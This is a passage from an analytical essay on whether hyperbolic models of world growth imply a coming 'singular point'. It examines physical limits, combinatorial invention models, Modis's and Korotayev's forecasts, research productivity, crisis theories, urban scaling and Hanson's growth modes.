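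Prices also pose a problem for growth in value alone. If output kept rising while supplies of food and energy stayed fixed, food and energy would have to make up an ever smaller share of all spending. Eventually one ordinary income could buy the world's entire supply, but the owners of that supply would be unlikely to keep selling at that price. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that even value in a much broader sense has a finite limit, though one far higher than the limit on economic growth, unless current physics is badly wrong.

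Expansion into space raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. In t years nobody can travel further than ct, where c is the speed of light. The resources within reach therefore grow at most with the volume of a sphere, (4/3)π(ct)³, which is to say with the cube of time. The percentage growth rate of t³ is 3/t, so it falls towards zero, whereas exponential growth needs a constant rate r. To keep its resources growing at that rate, a civilisation of radius R would have to push its border outwards at a speed of rR/3. This reaches the speed of light when

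R = 3c/r

At 2% growth, that is a radius of about 150 light-years. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) traces this "light cage limit" to a 2002 paper by McInnes, who thought that a civilisation reaching it would either collapse or agree to restrain its growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) applies the same limit to energy use. The geometry also allows another possibility, in which the civilisation keeps growing in proportion to the cube of time.

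The next table uses Karnofsky's count of atoms and assumes that resources are spread evenly through space.

| Growth | Years until one of today's economies per atom | Radius at which expansion needs light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8,100 | 150 light-years |
| 3% a year | 5,400 | 100 light-years |
| 30% a year | 610 | 11 light-years |
| 100% a year | 230 | 4.3 light-years |
| Doubling every month | 19 | 0.4 light-years |

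The true limit comes even sooner for the faster rates, because nobody could reach most of the galaxy's atoms in a few hundred years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* reports a similar limit for computing. The physicist Lawrence Krauss and a colleague calculated that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can last at most 600 years in any technological civilisation. Krauss later put the limit for our own civilisation at less than 400 years.

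These ceilings rule out endless exponential growth as well as endless hyperbolic growth, so a physical limit alone does not make our century special. Even under the tighter limit that Karnofsky cites for energy, 2.3% yearly growth could continue for 2,500 years before it needed the output of every star in the galaxy.

Karnofsky draws a more modest conclusion from the ceiling. Growth at today's rate can last for at most about 82 more centuries, so ours is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Some readers objected that a limit thousands of years away need not concern them now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the present rate of growth has only just begun. The modern era is certainly exceptional from that viewpoint, but the change of mode could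 still be thousands of years away, and only the fitted hyperbola places it in this century.

### Growth by combining old things

A model of invention shows how a singular point can arise and what removes it. In the model of Bellina and colleagues, new things come from combining existing ones, as printing combined movable type, ink and a press. With M elements there are M(M − 1)/2 possible pairs, plus all the larger combinations. Larger combinations are harder to make work, so the model lets a share s of single elements lead to something new, s² of pairs, s³ of triples and so on. Adding these up gives (1 + s)^M − 1. When M is large, the rate of invention is therefore

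dM/dt = ν(1 + s)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new element multiplies the rate by 1 + s. If y stands for the rate, it follows that

dy/dt = by², with b = ln(1 + s)

This is the same simple hyperbola, applied to the rate of turning points. Bellina and colleagues obtained s values of 0.67 from Modis's list and 0.84 from Panov's.

The equation assumes that invention proceeds continuously, but in the original version of the model, invention advances in steps of fixed length. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example that starts with two elements and turns every possible combination into a new element at each step. The totals are 2, 3, 7, 127 and about 10³⁸, and the next one has more than 10³⁷ digits. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the total remains finite however many steps are taken, so the sequence has no singular point.

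Cortês and colleagues treat the absence of a singular point as an artefact of the discrete steps. Bellina and colleagues instead treat the singular point as the artefact, because the equation is continuous while real systems are discrete and finite.

*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) describes a third version of the model, which also counts in whole elements but lets each new one appear at any moment, at random. If no elements disappear, their number becomes infinite at a finite time with probability 1. In one example starting with ten elements, this takes 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12. A minimum time per step therefore removes the singular point, whereas counting in whole elements alone does not. Cortês and colleagues place the split between the other two versions at the moment the doubling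 time becomes shorter than the step.

Every real process takes some time, so Bellina and colleagues are right that a real system never reaches the singular point. But their model does not specify the length of a step, so it does not determine how closely history could follow the hyperbola before diverging from it.

Their best reason for not predicting from t* is that the model leaves out the outside limits, such as scarce resources, that would actually slow a system down. Since t* comes only from past growth, it carries no information about when a limit will take effect.

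Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020, made it pass through the 2020 figure, and got a singular point in 2084, about when the United Nations expects population to peak. Population is already growing more slowly than the curve implies. It rose by an average of 75 million a year from 2020 to 2023, while the curve implies more than 120 million. They warn against reading meaning into a singular point that falls close to a notable event. An earlier fit to output per person had a singular point in 2005, and they consider its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis a coincidence.

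### What the singular point leaves open

As the population record showed, a hyperbola must stop fitting the data by its singular point at the latest, and that date changes when researchers refit the curve.

The direction of the change is also open. Close to t*, the real curve has to lie below the hyperbola, because the hyperbola rises past every finite level. But growth below the hyperbola can still be faster than today's, so a slowdown, a collapse and a long period of further acceleration would all meet this requirement.

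Small changes to the combining model produce very different futures:

- **Old inventions go out of use.** Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, found that if inventions age on a fixed time scale, the singular point disappears and the number of inventions ends up growing in a straight line. If old inventions stay available for much longer, a singular point can return.
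- **The supply of elements grows slowly.** Bellina and colleagues treat American patents as combinations of technology codes, the categories that the patent office assigns to inventions. The number of codes grew roughly in a straight line until 1980, and the number of patents grew exponentially, with no singular point.
- **The search for inventions needs resources.** In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), growth accelerates only while a society has enough resources to search for improvements. Societies can outgrow their lasting supply for a time by using up a stock, as Ice Age hunters did with large animals.
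- **Single inventions also improve by themselves.** Cortês and colleagues added this to their model and got steady exponential growth of 1% per step for about 200 steps, followed by an explosion. The exponential part gave essentially no warning of it.

All four start from the idea that inventions build on earlier ones, so we cannot use evidence for that idea to determine which new law will follow.

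Even a true singular point need not involve an infinite quantity. Johansen and Sornette describe a case in which the size follows

x = X − k√(t* − t)

with X and k constant. As t approaches t*, x rises to the finite value X, but its rate of increase, k/(2√(t* − t)), becomes infinite. A real system still could not follow this curve to the end, but the reason would be a limit on speed, not on size.

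Nothing dramatic has to happen on the date itself, either. Korotayev's formula will have stopped describing events before the start of 2029, perhaps decades earlier, so we cannot use it to predict what will happen that day. The mathematics allows the slowdown that Korotayev expects, but it also allows other outcomes, so the evidence for a slowdown has to come from measurements of recent change.

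## Is the change of mode a slowdown that has already begun?

Korotayev reads the singular point as an inflection point and thinks the slowdown has already begun. He dates its start to 1973 for both world population and world output, and believes that evolution as a whole also began to slow a few decades before his singular points of 2027 and 2029.

"Slowdown" can mean three things. Growth can fall below the hyperbola while its percentage rate stays constant. The percentage rate can fall while the amount added each year still rises. Or the amount added each year can fall, as happens after the inflection point of an S-shaped curve.

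### How an S-curve can pass for a hyperbola

The logistic curve, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, is nearly exponential at first, because K − X hardly changes while X is far below the ceiling K. Once X reaches a share p of the ceiling, the exponential that matched its beginning exceeds X by a fraction p/(1 − p) of X. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, tabulates this difference as 11% when X is at a tenth of the ceiling, 33% at a quarter and 100% at half. Noisy data would hide the difference for a long time.

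A logistic curve in calendar time cannot pass for a hyperbola, though, because its percentage growth rate only ever falls. LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, therefore combines the two laws:

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

Here y is the share of the ceiling reached. While y is small, this is the simple hyperbola, dy/dt = ky². The percentage growth rate peaks when y is one third, and the yearly increase peaks later, when y is one half.

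This equation supports the idea that t* marks an inflection. If k = 1 and y starts at one thousandth, the pure hyperbola becomes infinite after 1,000 units of time, and LePoire's curve reaches its midpoint after about 1,013. But LePoire's inflection comes slightly after the singular point, whereas Korotayev's comes half a century before it.

The percentage growth rate of world population peaked first, as expected, in the 1960s, and Modis's fitted curve puts the largest yearly increase in 1997. World output has passed the first of these peaks at most. It grew by about 5% a year from 1950 to 1973, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison, and by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Slower population growth accounts for about half of that fall. The economy still adds more output each year than it did in 1973 because it is now more than four times as large, so 1973 was a peak in its percentage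 growth rate and not an inflection point.

The ceiling of an S-curve is also hard to estimate from its early part. In 2012 Modis claimed that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%. He also fitted an S-curve to cumulative US oil production, which implied that yearly production was past its peak. Yearly production did fall by almost half between 1970 and 2008, but then shale drilling opened a new supply, and by 2018 production was above its 1970 peak.

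### Modis's forecasts and LePoire's mirror

Modis avoids the problem with calendar time by plotting his milestones against their number in the sequence. The gaps between milestones shrink in the first half of his curve, much as they do on a hyperbola, and lengthen after the midpoint.

In 2002, Modis put the midpoint of the logistic curve at about 1990 and forecast the next milestones for 2038, 2083 and 2152. He gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the exponential. The exponential would have placed all remaining milestones within the 26 years after 2000, which he thought contrary to common sense.

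In his 2020 update, Modis moved the next milestone on the logistic curve to around 2033 and suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) counted five milestones implied by the exponential trend that never appeared, the last due in 2021. He still saw nothing since the 1990s comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

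A year later, Modis (2025) dated the emergence of AI as a milestone to 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast. His paper, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, fits a new curve to human history alone.

LePoire predicts a similar future from a different argument. He divides the past into three phases by how each stores information: life with genes, mind with brains, and civilisation with writing. They began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Each phase has about six steps, and each step is shorter than the last by a factor of about √10, or 3.2, so each phase is about 1,000 times shorter than the one before. If the pattern continued, the next two phases would last about five years and then two days, which "obviously will not happen" (Science 2.0). LePoire instead expects three more phases that repeat the earlier ones in reverse, at an ever slower pace.

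The table compares these forecasts. The last column mirrors LePoire's most recent transitions around the year 2000, his illustrative midpoint.

| Milestone after the Internet | Modis, 2002 | Modis, 2025 | LePoire's transitions, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2038 | 2023 (AI) | 2050 |
| Second | 2083 | 2052 | 2150 |
| Third | 2152 | 2092 | 2500 |
| Fourth | 2276 | 2163 | 3500 |
| Fifth | 2521 | 2310 | 7000 |

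Modis's two columns show how sensitive the method is to changes in the list of milestones. After he counted AI and revised his list, the third milestone moved forward by 60 years and the fifth by more than two centuries.

Modis's data also do not yet show the slowdown he predicts. From the Renaissance onwards, the gaps between events in his newer list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They shrink less regularly than before, but the latest is the shortest. His forecast of longer gaps depends on very few events because, as he says, everything before the Renaissance fits a pure exponential.

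Another difficulty is that Modis has changed his account of what the curve measures. In 2002, he used one divided by the gap as a measure of the *change* in complexity, and concluded that complexity would grow more slowly. In his later papers he treats the same quantity as complexity itself, and concludes that complexity will fall. He supports this by analogy with cream mixing into a cup of coffee, which is simple to describe before and after mixing but complicated in between. The analogy is doubtful because a cup left to itself becomes uniform, while the Earth receives a steady supply of energy from the Sun. And if each milestone adds some complexity, the total keeps growing even when the additions get smaller.

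The symmetry LePoire sees between the two halves of history is weaker as evidence, because it comes from the curve he chose. His best example is fundamental physics, where discoveries came fastest in the 1920s and he expects a last stage to be half complete by 2180. A slowdown in one science does not show that the second half of history will repeat the first in reverse.

### Are new ideas becoming rarer?

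Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, counted 7,198 events since the Middle Ages in a published chronology of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. A curve fitted to these rates peaked in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

Huebner's peak comes so early because he divides by population, and he acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. The singular point concerns the total rate, which can be estimated by multiplying his fitted curve by world population. This gives about 21 events a year in 1873, a peak of about 41 around 1980, and, by extrapolation, about 23 in 2024. The peak in the total is close to Korotayev's date.

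The selection problem affects this count as much as it does the lists of turning points, but it can work in the other direction. A reference book has limited space, and if its compilers gave every decade the same number of entries, innovation per person would seem to fall as fast as population grew, however much people actually invented. Huebner's source has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. He argues that removing such minor items would make the decline steeper, but important recent inventions may also be missing because nobody has recognised them yet.

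Huebner's second measure, American patents per person, does not require judging which innovations are important. It peaked in 1916 and, according to Reason (2005), had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. That recovery fits poorly with a theory in which technology is approaching a limit.

Economists find a clearer slowdown in rich countries. In Western Europe, output per person grew by about 4% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by less than 2% over the following quarter-century, though part of the earlier growth was recovery from the war. In the United States, the economist Robert Gordon argues, the strong productivity growth from 1996 to 2004 was a temporary blip, and growth will at best return to its lower rate of 1973 to 1996 (as summarised in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

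Bloom and colleagues themselves asked how much research it takes to keep growth going. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in the whole American economy by total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. It calculates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers. It then repeats the exercise for narrower fields, in case new kinds of products were distorting the national figures.

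| Case | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|
| American economy since the 1930s | Down by a factor of 41 |
| Density of computer chips | −6.8% a year |
| Crop yields | About −5% a year |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | About −5% a year |
| Individual firms, on average | About −10% a year |

Research effort in the American economy rose 23-fold over the same period, which limited the fall in the growth rate to less than half. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

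Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant percentage growth is an odd standard. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as many transistors per unit of area as the first did. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds nearly two million times as much. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

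Percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether a singular point is near, because hyperbolic growth requires a percentage growth rate that keeps rising. The American economy's growth rate did not keep rising, even with 23 times the research effort. This is strong evidence against continuing hyperbolic growth, but it is compatible with steady exponential growth for as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

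### What a shrinking population would do

That number cannot rise for ever if population falls, and the United Nations expects population to start falling in the 2080s. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, showed in 2022 that a shrinking population can stop living standards from rising, because fewer people produce fewer new ideas.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that researchers remain a constant share of the population, which shrinks at a rate η, and that technology now improves at a rate g. If each 1% improvement makes the next one β% harder, technology can only ever improve by a further factor of

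(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

Suppose g is 1% a year and η is 0.5%. If β is 3.1, the American estimate, technology would less than double from its current level. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, it would grow at most about sevenfold. In both cases technology would level off, even without a natural limit on it.

Modis expects this effect much sooner. His complexity curve follows the yearly increase in population with a delay of 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. He concludes that slower population growth leads to less innovation a generation later. But in Jones's argument the supply of ideas depends on the number of people, which will keep rising for decades. A falling population could explain a slowdown in the next century better than one that began in 1973.

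The calculation also assumes that all researchers are human. AI systems now do a growing share of research, and if they can replace human researchers, the number of researchers no longer depends on births. Huebner also named AI among the inventions that might reverse the decline he found.

### Is fifty years long enough?

The hyperbola places many events in its last decades, so even fifty years matter in a record of four billion. Korotayev's formula for Modis's milestones implies about six turning points between 1973 and the start of 2026. Modis counts two, the Internet and AI. If his count is right, it is good reason to think the rate has fallen below the hyperbola.

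Whether it will stay there is much less certain. On Panov's list, the gaps nearly stopped shortening during the Middle Ages, then began to shorten again. Someone living in 1400 could have concluded that the acceleration was over.

If the slowdown is real and lasts, discoveries would continue at a slower pace, so life after the inflection need not be stagnant. LePoire expects a stable or declining population, more efficient use of energy and smaller income gaps. In *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* he adds that people would have more time to test new technologies before depending on them, and their skills would become obsolete more slowly. Modis is gloomier because he thinks people thrive while complexity is rising, and he would like society to flatten the curve by slowing down voluntarily. On his 2025 forecast, someone born in 2170 could live to 80 without seeing a milestone, whereas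 someone born in 1945 who reached that age saw three.

A new milestone well before 2050 would count against Modis's view, because the gaps between milestones would still be shrinking. But he changed his mind about AI within about a year, so economic output is a better test. If the world economy grew faster than 5% a year for a decade or more, growth would exceed its pre-1973 rate, and the turn Korotayev describes would have been only a pause.

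In the HSE University interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, Korotayev says that a singularity occurred in 2018 and that the world is now decelerating, but that a new acceleration will begin in 2030, with its own singular point around 2106. This forecast makes his view harder to refute, because slow growth before 2030 and fast growth after it would both fit. Only a lasting slowdown, with growth still slow well into the 2030s, would count against it.

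## Could the change of mode be a crisis that civilisation must survive?

The slowdown that Korotayev describes could pass without much harm, but Panov expects a more dangerous change of mode. In his scheme, each turning point resolves a crisis. If turning points crowd together near the singular point, so do the crises, which is why Panov calls it "a crisis of crises". A civilisation that cannot solve them declines or perishes.

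Panov's definition of a turning point requires a crisis, so crises crowd together wherever his turning points do. Modis did not require a crisis for his milestones, yet they lie on nearly the same curve, so we cannot judge the danger from the curve's shape. Panov's list also includes only crises that life survived, because otherwise we would not exist to compile it. We therefore cannot use it to estimate how often such crises end badly.

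### What a surviving civilisation would be like

Panov assumes that a civilisation has survived and works out what survival required. Such a civilisation must deter aggression, because weapons grow deadlier while resources run short. It must limit consumption and put shared interests above those of states and corporations, since the crises are global. It must also care about nature so deeply that this becomes "a social instinct". Panov calls this change humanisation, though he includes laws and punishments as well as morals.

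Panov argues that a civilisation able to destroy itself probably won't last long without strong restraints. This is the best-supported part of his picture because it is conditional. He does not claim that our civilisation will develop those restraints in time, and the signs of progress he cites are mixed. One is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which the United States never ratified and Canada later left.

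He also expects survivors to grow by using the Earth's resources better instead of expanding into space. He argues that a few decades are too short to build cheap and clean mass transport even to orbit. Forecasters in the 1970s expected a space station for 25 to 100 people and an orbiting solar power station of five million kilowatts, and neither existed by the end of the century. The argument about timing is reasonable, but some of its evidence is out of date. In 2015 Panov wrote of a sharp decline in space activity, but yearly orbital launches have since risen to several times their early-2000s level. He leaves open whether expansion could follow later.

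The next step is what Panov, following the writer Stanisław Lem, calls the information crisis. Science had been doubling in size every 10 to 15 years, and in 1963 Lem expected this growth to end between 1990 and 2030. Panov argues that each new discovery costs more than the last, so on a fixed budget discoveries become rarer. The public then loses interest, governments cut funding, and discoveries become rarer still. Ethical objections, such as those to human cloning, also close off some research. Panov sees no serious grounds for thinking that nature is running out of things to discover, but he thinks widespread belief that it is could also harm science.

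Bloom and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, which supports the claim that costs are rising. The loss of interest is conjecture, and research effort kept growing in their American data. Panov expects science to lose its leading role, and his main candidate to replace it is the study of messages from other civilisations. He expects these messages to be mostly about art, history and religion, because any civilisation at that stage would already know the physics. Nobody has received such a message. He mentions artificial intelligence as another way out of the crisis, and it could make discoveries cheaper again. Panov warns that this kind of reasoning from the past "cannot be used as a proof of anything".

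Finally, Panov expects survivors to extend their ethics to space, an idea he calls exo-humanism. Engineers already sterilise spacecraft bound for Mars, and in 2003 NASA destroyed the Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere so that it could not carry microbes to the moon Europa. But these precautions also stop Earth microbes from spoiling the search for alien life, so they are weak evidence of concern for the aliens. Panov also claims, more generally, that a humane society cannot be aggressive towards outsiders. This is conjecture too, and it conflicts with the work he bases his hopes for restraint on.

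### Does restraint keep pace with power?

That work is Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance, according to which a society with more powerful technology needs better restraints on behaviour to survive. Nazaretyan writes it as

Sᵢ = f₁(R)/f₂(T)

Here Sᵢ is a society's ability to avoid disasters of its own making, R is the quality of its cultural restraints and T is its technological power. He does not specify the functions f₁ and f₂, but each rises with the quantity in its brackets. More technology protects a society from outside shocks such as changes in climate, but makes it more vulnerable to its own leaders and moods. Societies whose restraints fall too far behind their technology destroy themselves, so the survivors are those whose restraints caught up.

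In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, Nazaretyan (2009) gives the example of a hunting people in the mountains of Indochina who obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. They wiped out the local game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. He thinks the same process usually takes centuries. Success with a new technology makes people feel omnipotent and eager for "small victorious wars" just when they most need caution.

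To test the law, Nazaretyan compares violent deaths with population. If restraint has kept pace with power, the share of people who die by violence should not rise as weapons improve. He puts war deaths in the twentieth century at 100 to 120 million, about 1% of the people in three successive generations. He finds a similar share for the nineteenth century, based on 35 million deaths. But in his 2017 paper he cites Chinese historians who put the deaths from the Opium Wars and the Taiping Rebellion alone at 60 to 100 million, which would raise the nineteenth-century share to at least 2%. Depending on which nineteenth-century estimate is used, the share of people killed in war either stayed about level in the twentieth century or fell by at least half.

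Over a longer period, Rutar (2024), in *Establishing an inverted U-shaped pattern of violence and war*, finds that violence rose and then fell. It caused about 2% of deaths among nomadic hunter-gatherers, became more common when people settled in larger and more unequal groups, and declined under states, especially modern ones. Rutar stresses that the data are sparse, and researchers still disagree about how typical of prehistory small nomadic bands were.

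His pattern contradicts a simple version of the law, in which violence falls as tools improve. Nazaretyan could answer that restraint lagged for several thousand years before catching up. But he has no separate measure of restraint, so he can interpret any rise in violence as a lag and any fall as a recovery, and no pattern would count against the law. He acknowledged in 2009 that the law's universal validity was hypothetical and that he was still working out how to measure R and T.

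Even a reliable fall in violence would be weak evidence that civilisation can survive a concentration of crises. The average death rate can fall while the worst possible disaster becomes deadlier, as happened after the invention of nuclear weapons. In *Overcoming the Social-Evolutionary Paradox of Violence*, Rozov (2023) also finds moral progress hard to reconcile with the growing scale and efficiency of organised violence.

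Nazaretyan expects history to take one of three paths around the middle of this century. Civilisation could break down, and the Earth would eventually become as lifeless as the Moon. It could stabilise at its present complexity, which he thinks would only postpone the collapse. Or it could become more complex and begin to influence events beyond the Earth. Nazaretyan (2018) holds in *The Polyfurcation Century* that the actions of people now alive will determine which path history takes.

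In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation an even chance of surviving the century. Nazaretyan made the same estimate at the time, but by 2017 he found it too optimistic. From 2000 to 2010, violence killed about 500,000 people a year, or roughly 7 per 100,000. He considered this a record low, but thought that leaders and the public had become keener on war since 2011. These odds are personal judgements, which he did not calculate from the law.

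Nazaretyan's main worry is that groups have always kept the peace among their members by directing hostility at outsiders. He thinks Europe was relatively peaceful between 1648 and 1914 because it could direct its aggression at the rest of the world. If he is right, societies can become gentler at home while remaining violent abroad, which is the combination that Panov rules out for civilisations that survive. A united planet would have no outsiders, and Nazaretyan does not know whether enough people could find meaning in life without an enemy.

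### Cities that have to keep innovating

Another argument for repeated crises comes from the study of cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, including the physicist Geoffrey West, compared hundreds of cities and found that many quantities Y follow the formula Y = Y₀N^β, where N is the city's population and Y₀ is a constant. If β is above 1, larger cities have more of the quantity per person.

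| Quantity | β | In a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 2.4 times as many |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | 2.2 times as many |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 2.2 times as much |
| Household water use, China | 1.01 | 2.0 times as much |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.8 times as much |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | 1.7 times as many |

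The authors attribute exponents above 1 to social contact, which spreads ideas as well as crime and disease. To get from this comparison to growth, they assume that a city spends its resources Y on two things. Each inhabitant costs R a year to maintain, and each additional one costs E. This gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

When β is above 1, a city below a certain size cannot cover its upkeep and shrinks. Above that size, resources grow faster than upkeep, so the upkeep term matters less and less. The percentage growth rate is then nearly proportional to N^(β−1), so it rises with population. With β = 2, the population follows the simple hyperbola. With β = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the population becomes infinite after about 770 years.

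The time left until the singular point is roughly

t_c = E/[(β − 1)Y₀N^(β−1)]

Resources run out before then, so the city stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation postpones the singular point. Reaching a larger size does not postpone it, because the unchanged equation leads to the same date from any point on the curve. The innovation has to change Y₀, R or E so that the city grows more slowly for a while than it otherwise would. Growth then speeds up again towards a new singular point. Bettencourt and colleagues found such a pattern in New York's population between 1780 and 2004, with ever shorter bursts of accelerating growth separated by brief slowdowns.

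The paper concludes that innovations must arrive at ever shorter intervals, because a larger N makes t_c shorter. With β = 1.2, a city ten times as large has 37% less time. This assumes that E and Y₀ stay fixed, and an innovation that changed them enough could make the next interval longer than the last. The interval also depends strongly on β. The paper estimates it at about 50 years for a city of a million people, which is what its formula gives for β = 1.1, but for β = 1.2 the formula gives about six years.

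A more basic problem is that the exponents come from comparing different cities at one date, while the equation describes one city over time. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) show in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* that the two can differ greatly. Across 19 cities, built-up area had an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, but within each city, area grew roughly in proportion to population, an exponent near 1. For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent is 1.13 when cities are compared at one date, but averages 4 to 5 when each city is followed over time. Bettencourt has pointed out that exponents measured over time become very large when a quantity has a strong upward trend independent of population. That may explain the high figure for wages, but it doesn't justify using 1.13 to predict one city's growth.

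*Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports the same conflict for output, household electricity and road length in Chinese cities. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) reports that most quantities in England and Wales grow in proportion to population, and that some exponents move from above 1 to below 1 when researchers redraw city boundaries. The equation has a singular point only if β is above 1, so these uncertainties leave open whether it has one.

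### Burnout or awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the growth equation to a whole planet. They argue that once people interact mainly through the internet, the world may behave like a single city with β above 1. It then needs innovations at ever shorter intervals, until the next one is due sooner than people can produce it. A single late innovation would probably be enough to cause a collapse or a major setback. They call this asymptotic burnout.

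The alternative is homeostatic awakening, in which a civilisation recognises where it is heading and prioritises stability and well-being over growth. It has to recognise this early enough to work out how to change course before burnout. Wong and Bartlett count the 2007 paper on cities as part of humanity's awakening. They do not know how a civilisation would make the change.

Their precedents are the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the cut in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. In each case governments restrained one harmful activity while the world economy kept growing. These cases are good evidence that countries can cooperate to limit a harmful activity, but not that they could give up growth or that survival requires giving it up.

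Wong and Bartlett also claim that if β is between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in theory meet every deadline for ever, because the intervals between resets add up to an infinite time. That is true if the population grows by the same number of people in each interval. If it doubles each time, the intervals shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite for any β above 1, as in Panov's law. Growth by a constant factor is the more natural assumption, because a city that resets at the same fraction of each deadline grows by the same factor every time. So if the equation were right, burnout would be harder to avoid than they suggest.

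They add that contacts between machines might push β above 2, which would guarantee an end date. Bettencourt and colleagues, in their supporting information, treat 2 as the upper limit, which a city would reach only if everyone in it knew everyone else. For β to exceed 2, the number of machines would have to grow faster than the number of people.

The world also differs from a city in two ways that matter for the equation: it cannot grow by attracting people from elsewhere, and there are no other worlds to compare it with when estimating its β. In the equation, all spare resources go into producing more people, but the demographic transition broke that link. That change of mode required neither a collapse nor a collective decision to abandon growth. Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilisation might reach stability by accident, and population may be an example. Their argument could still apply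 to energy use, which continues to grow, but they would need a different equation.

### The silence of the sky

Panov, Nazaretyan, and Wong and Bartlett all use their theories to address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations if intelligent life is common in the galaxy. Wong and Bartlett suggest that civilisations either collapse or stop wanting to expand, and that both kinds are hard to detect from a distance. Those close to burnout may be the easiest to detect, because they disturb their planets the most. Panov thinks that survivors use modest amounts of energy and send messages only in narrow beams, which we would easily miss. Nazaretyan considers the bleaker possibility that minds cannot learn enough self-control and every technological civilisation destroys itself.

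The silence does not favour any of these explanations over the simpler one that intelligent life is rare. These explanations also require nearly all civilisations to behave alike, because a single one that kept expanding could spread across the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Wong and Bartlett think that any social beings who exchange information would build something like cities, but they acknowledge that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth. We can generalise only from our own civilisation, which has not yet gone through such a crisis.

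Survivors need not be wise or peaceful, either. A civilisation might survive by luck, or because one power imposed order by force. Panov's broad definition of humanisation, which includes punishment, could cover order imposed by force. Such a civilisation might not object to expanding. Panov accepts that some survivors could take up large-scale engineering in space, and he recommends searching for its traces as well as for narrow beams.

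## Could the change of mode be a jump to faster growth?

Growth can also stop following a hyperbola by jumping to a faster but finite rate. On one reading of economic history, this has happened twice, when farming began and when industry began. Robin Hanson measured both jumps and asked what a third would look like.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three exponential curves, each with its own constant doubling time, to estimates of world output since two million BCE. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision. The last column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

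| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Growth it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 590-fold by 2000 |

If the next jump is as large as one of these two, the economy will double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson also treats the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, because the size of the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years. If the next jump is as large as the one from brain growth to hunting, the economy will double every 2.1 weeks.

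A new mode could arrive with little warning. Hanson describes it starting as a small sector that grows quickly inside the old economy. Most such sectors slow down because the rest of the economy limits them, but very rarely one transforms the economy around it. A sector that doubled every month could start as a millionth of the economy and match the rest within 20 months. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

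He found one possible precedent in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Someone looking for the next mode would therefore look for small activities that double very quickly, though most of them would be false alarms.

### What two jumps can establish

The estimate of one or two weeks is much less certain than it looks. Hanson fitted the same data almost equally well with a sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for three modes with adjustable transitions. The four-exponential model splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps. Under that model, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years, depending on which past jump the next one resembles.

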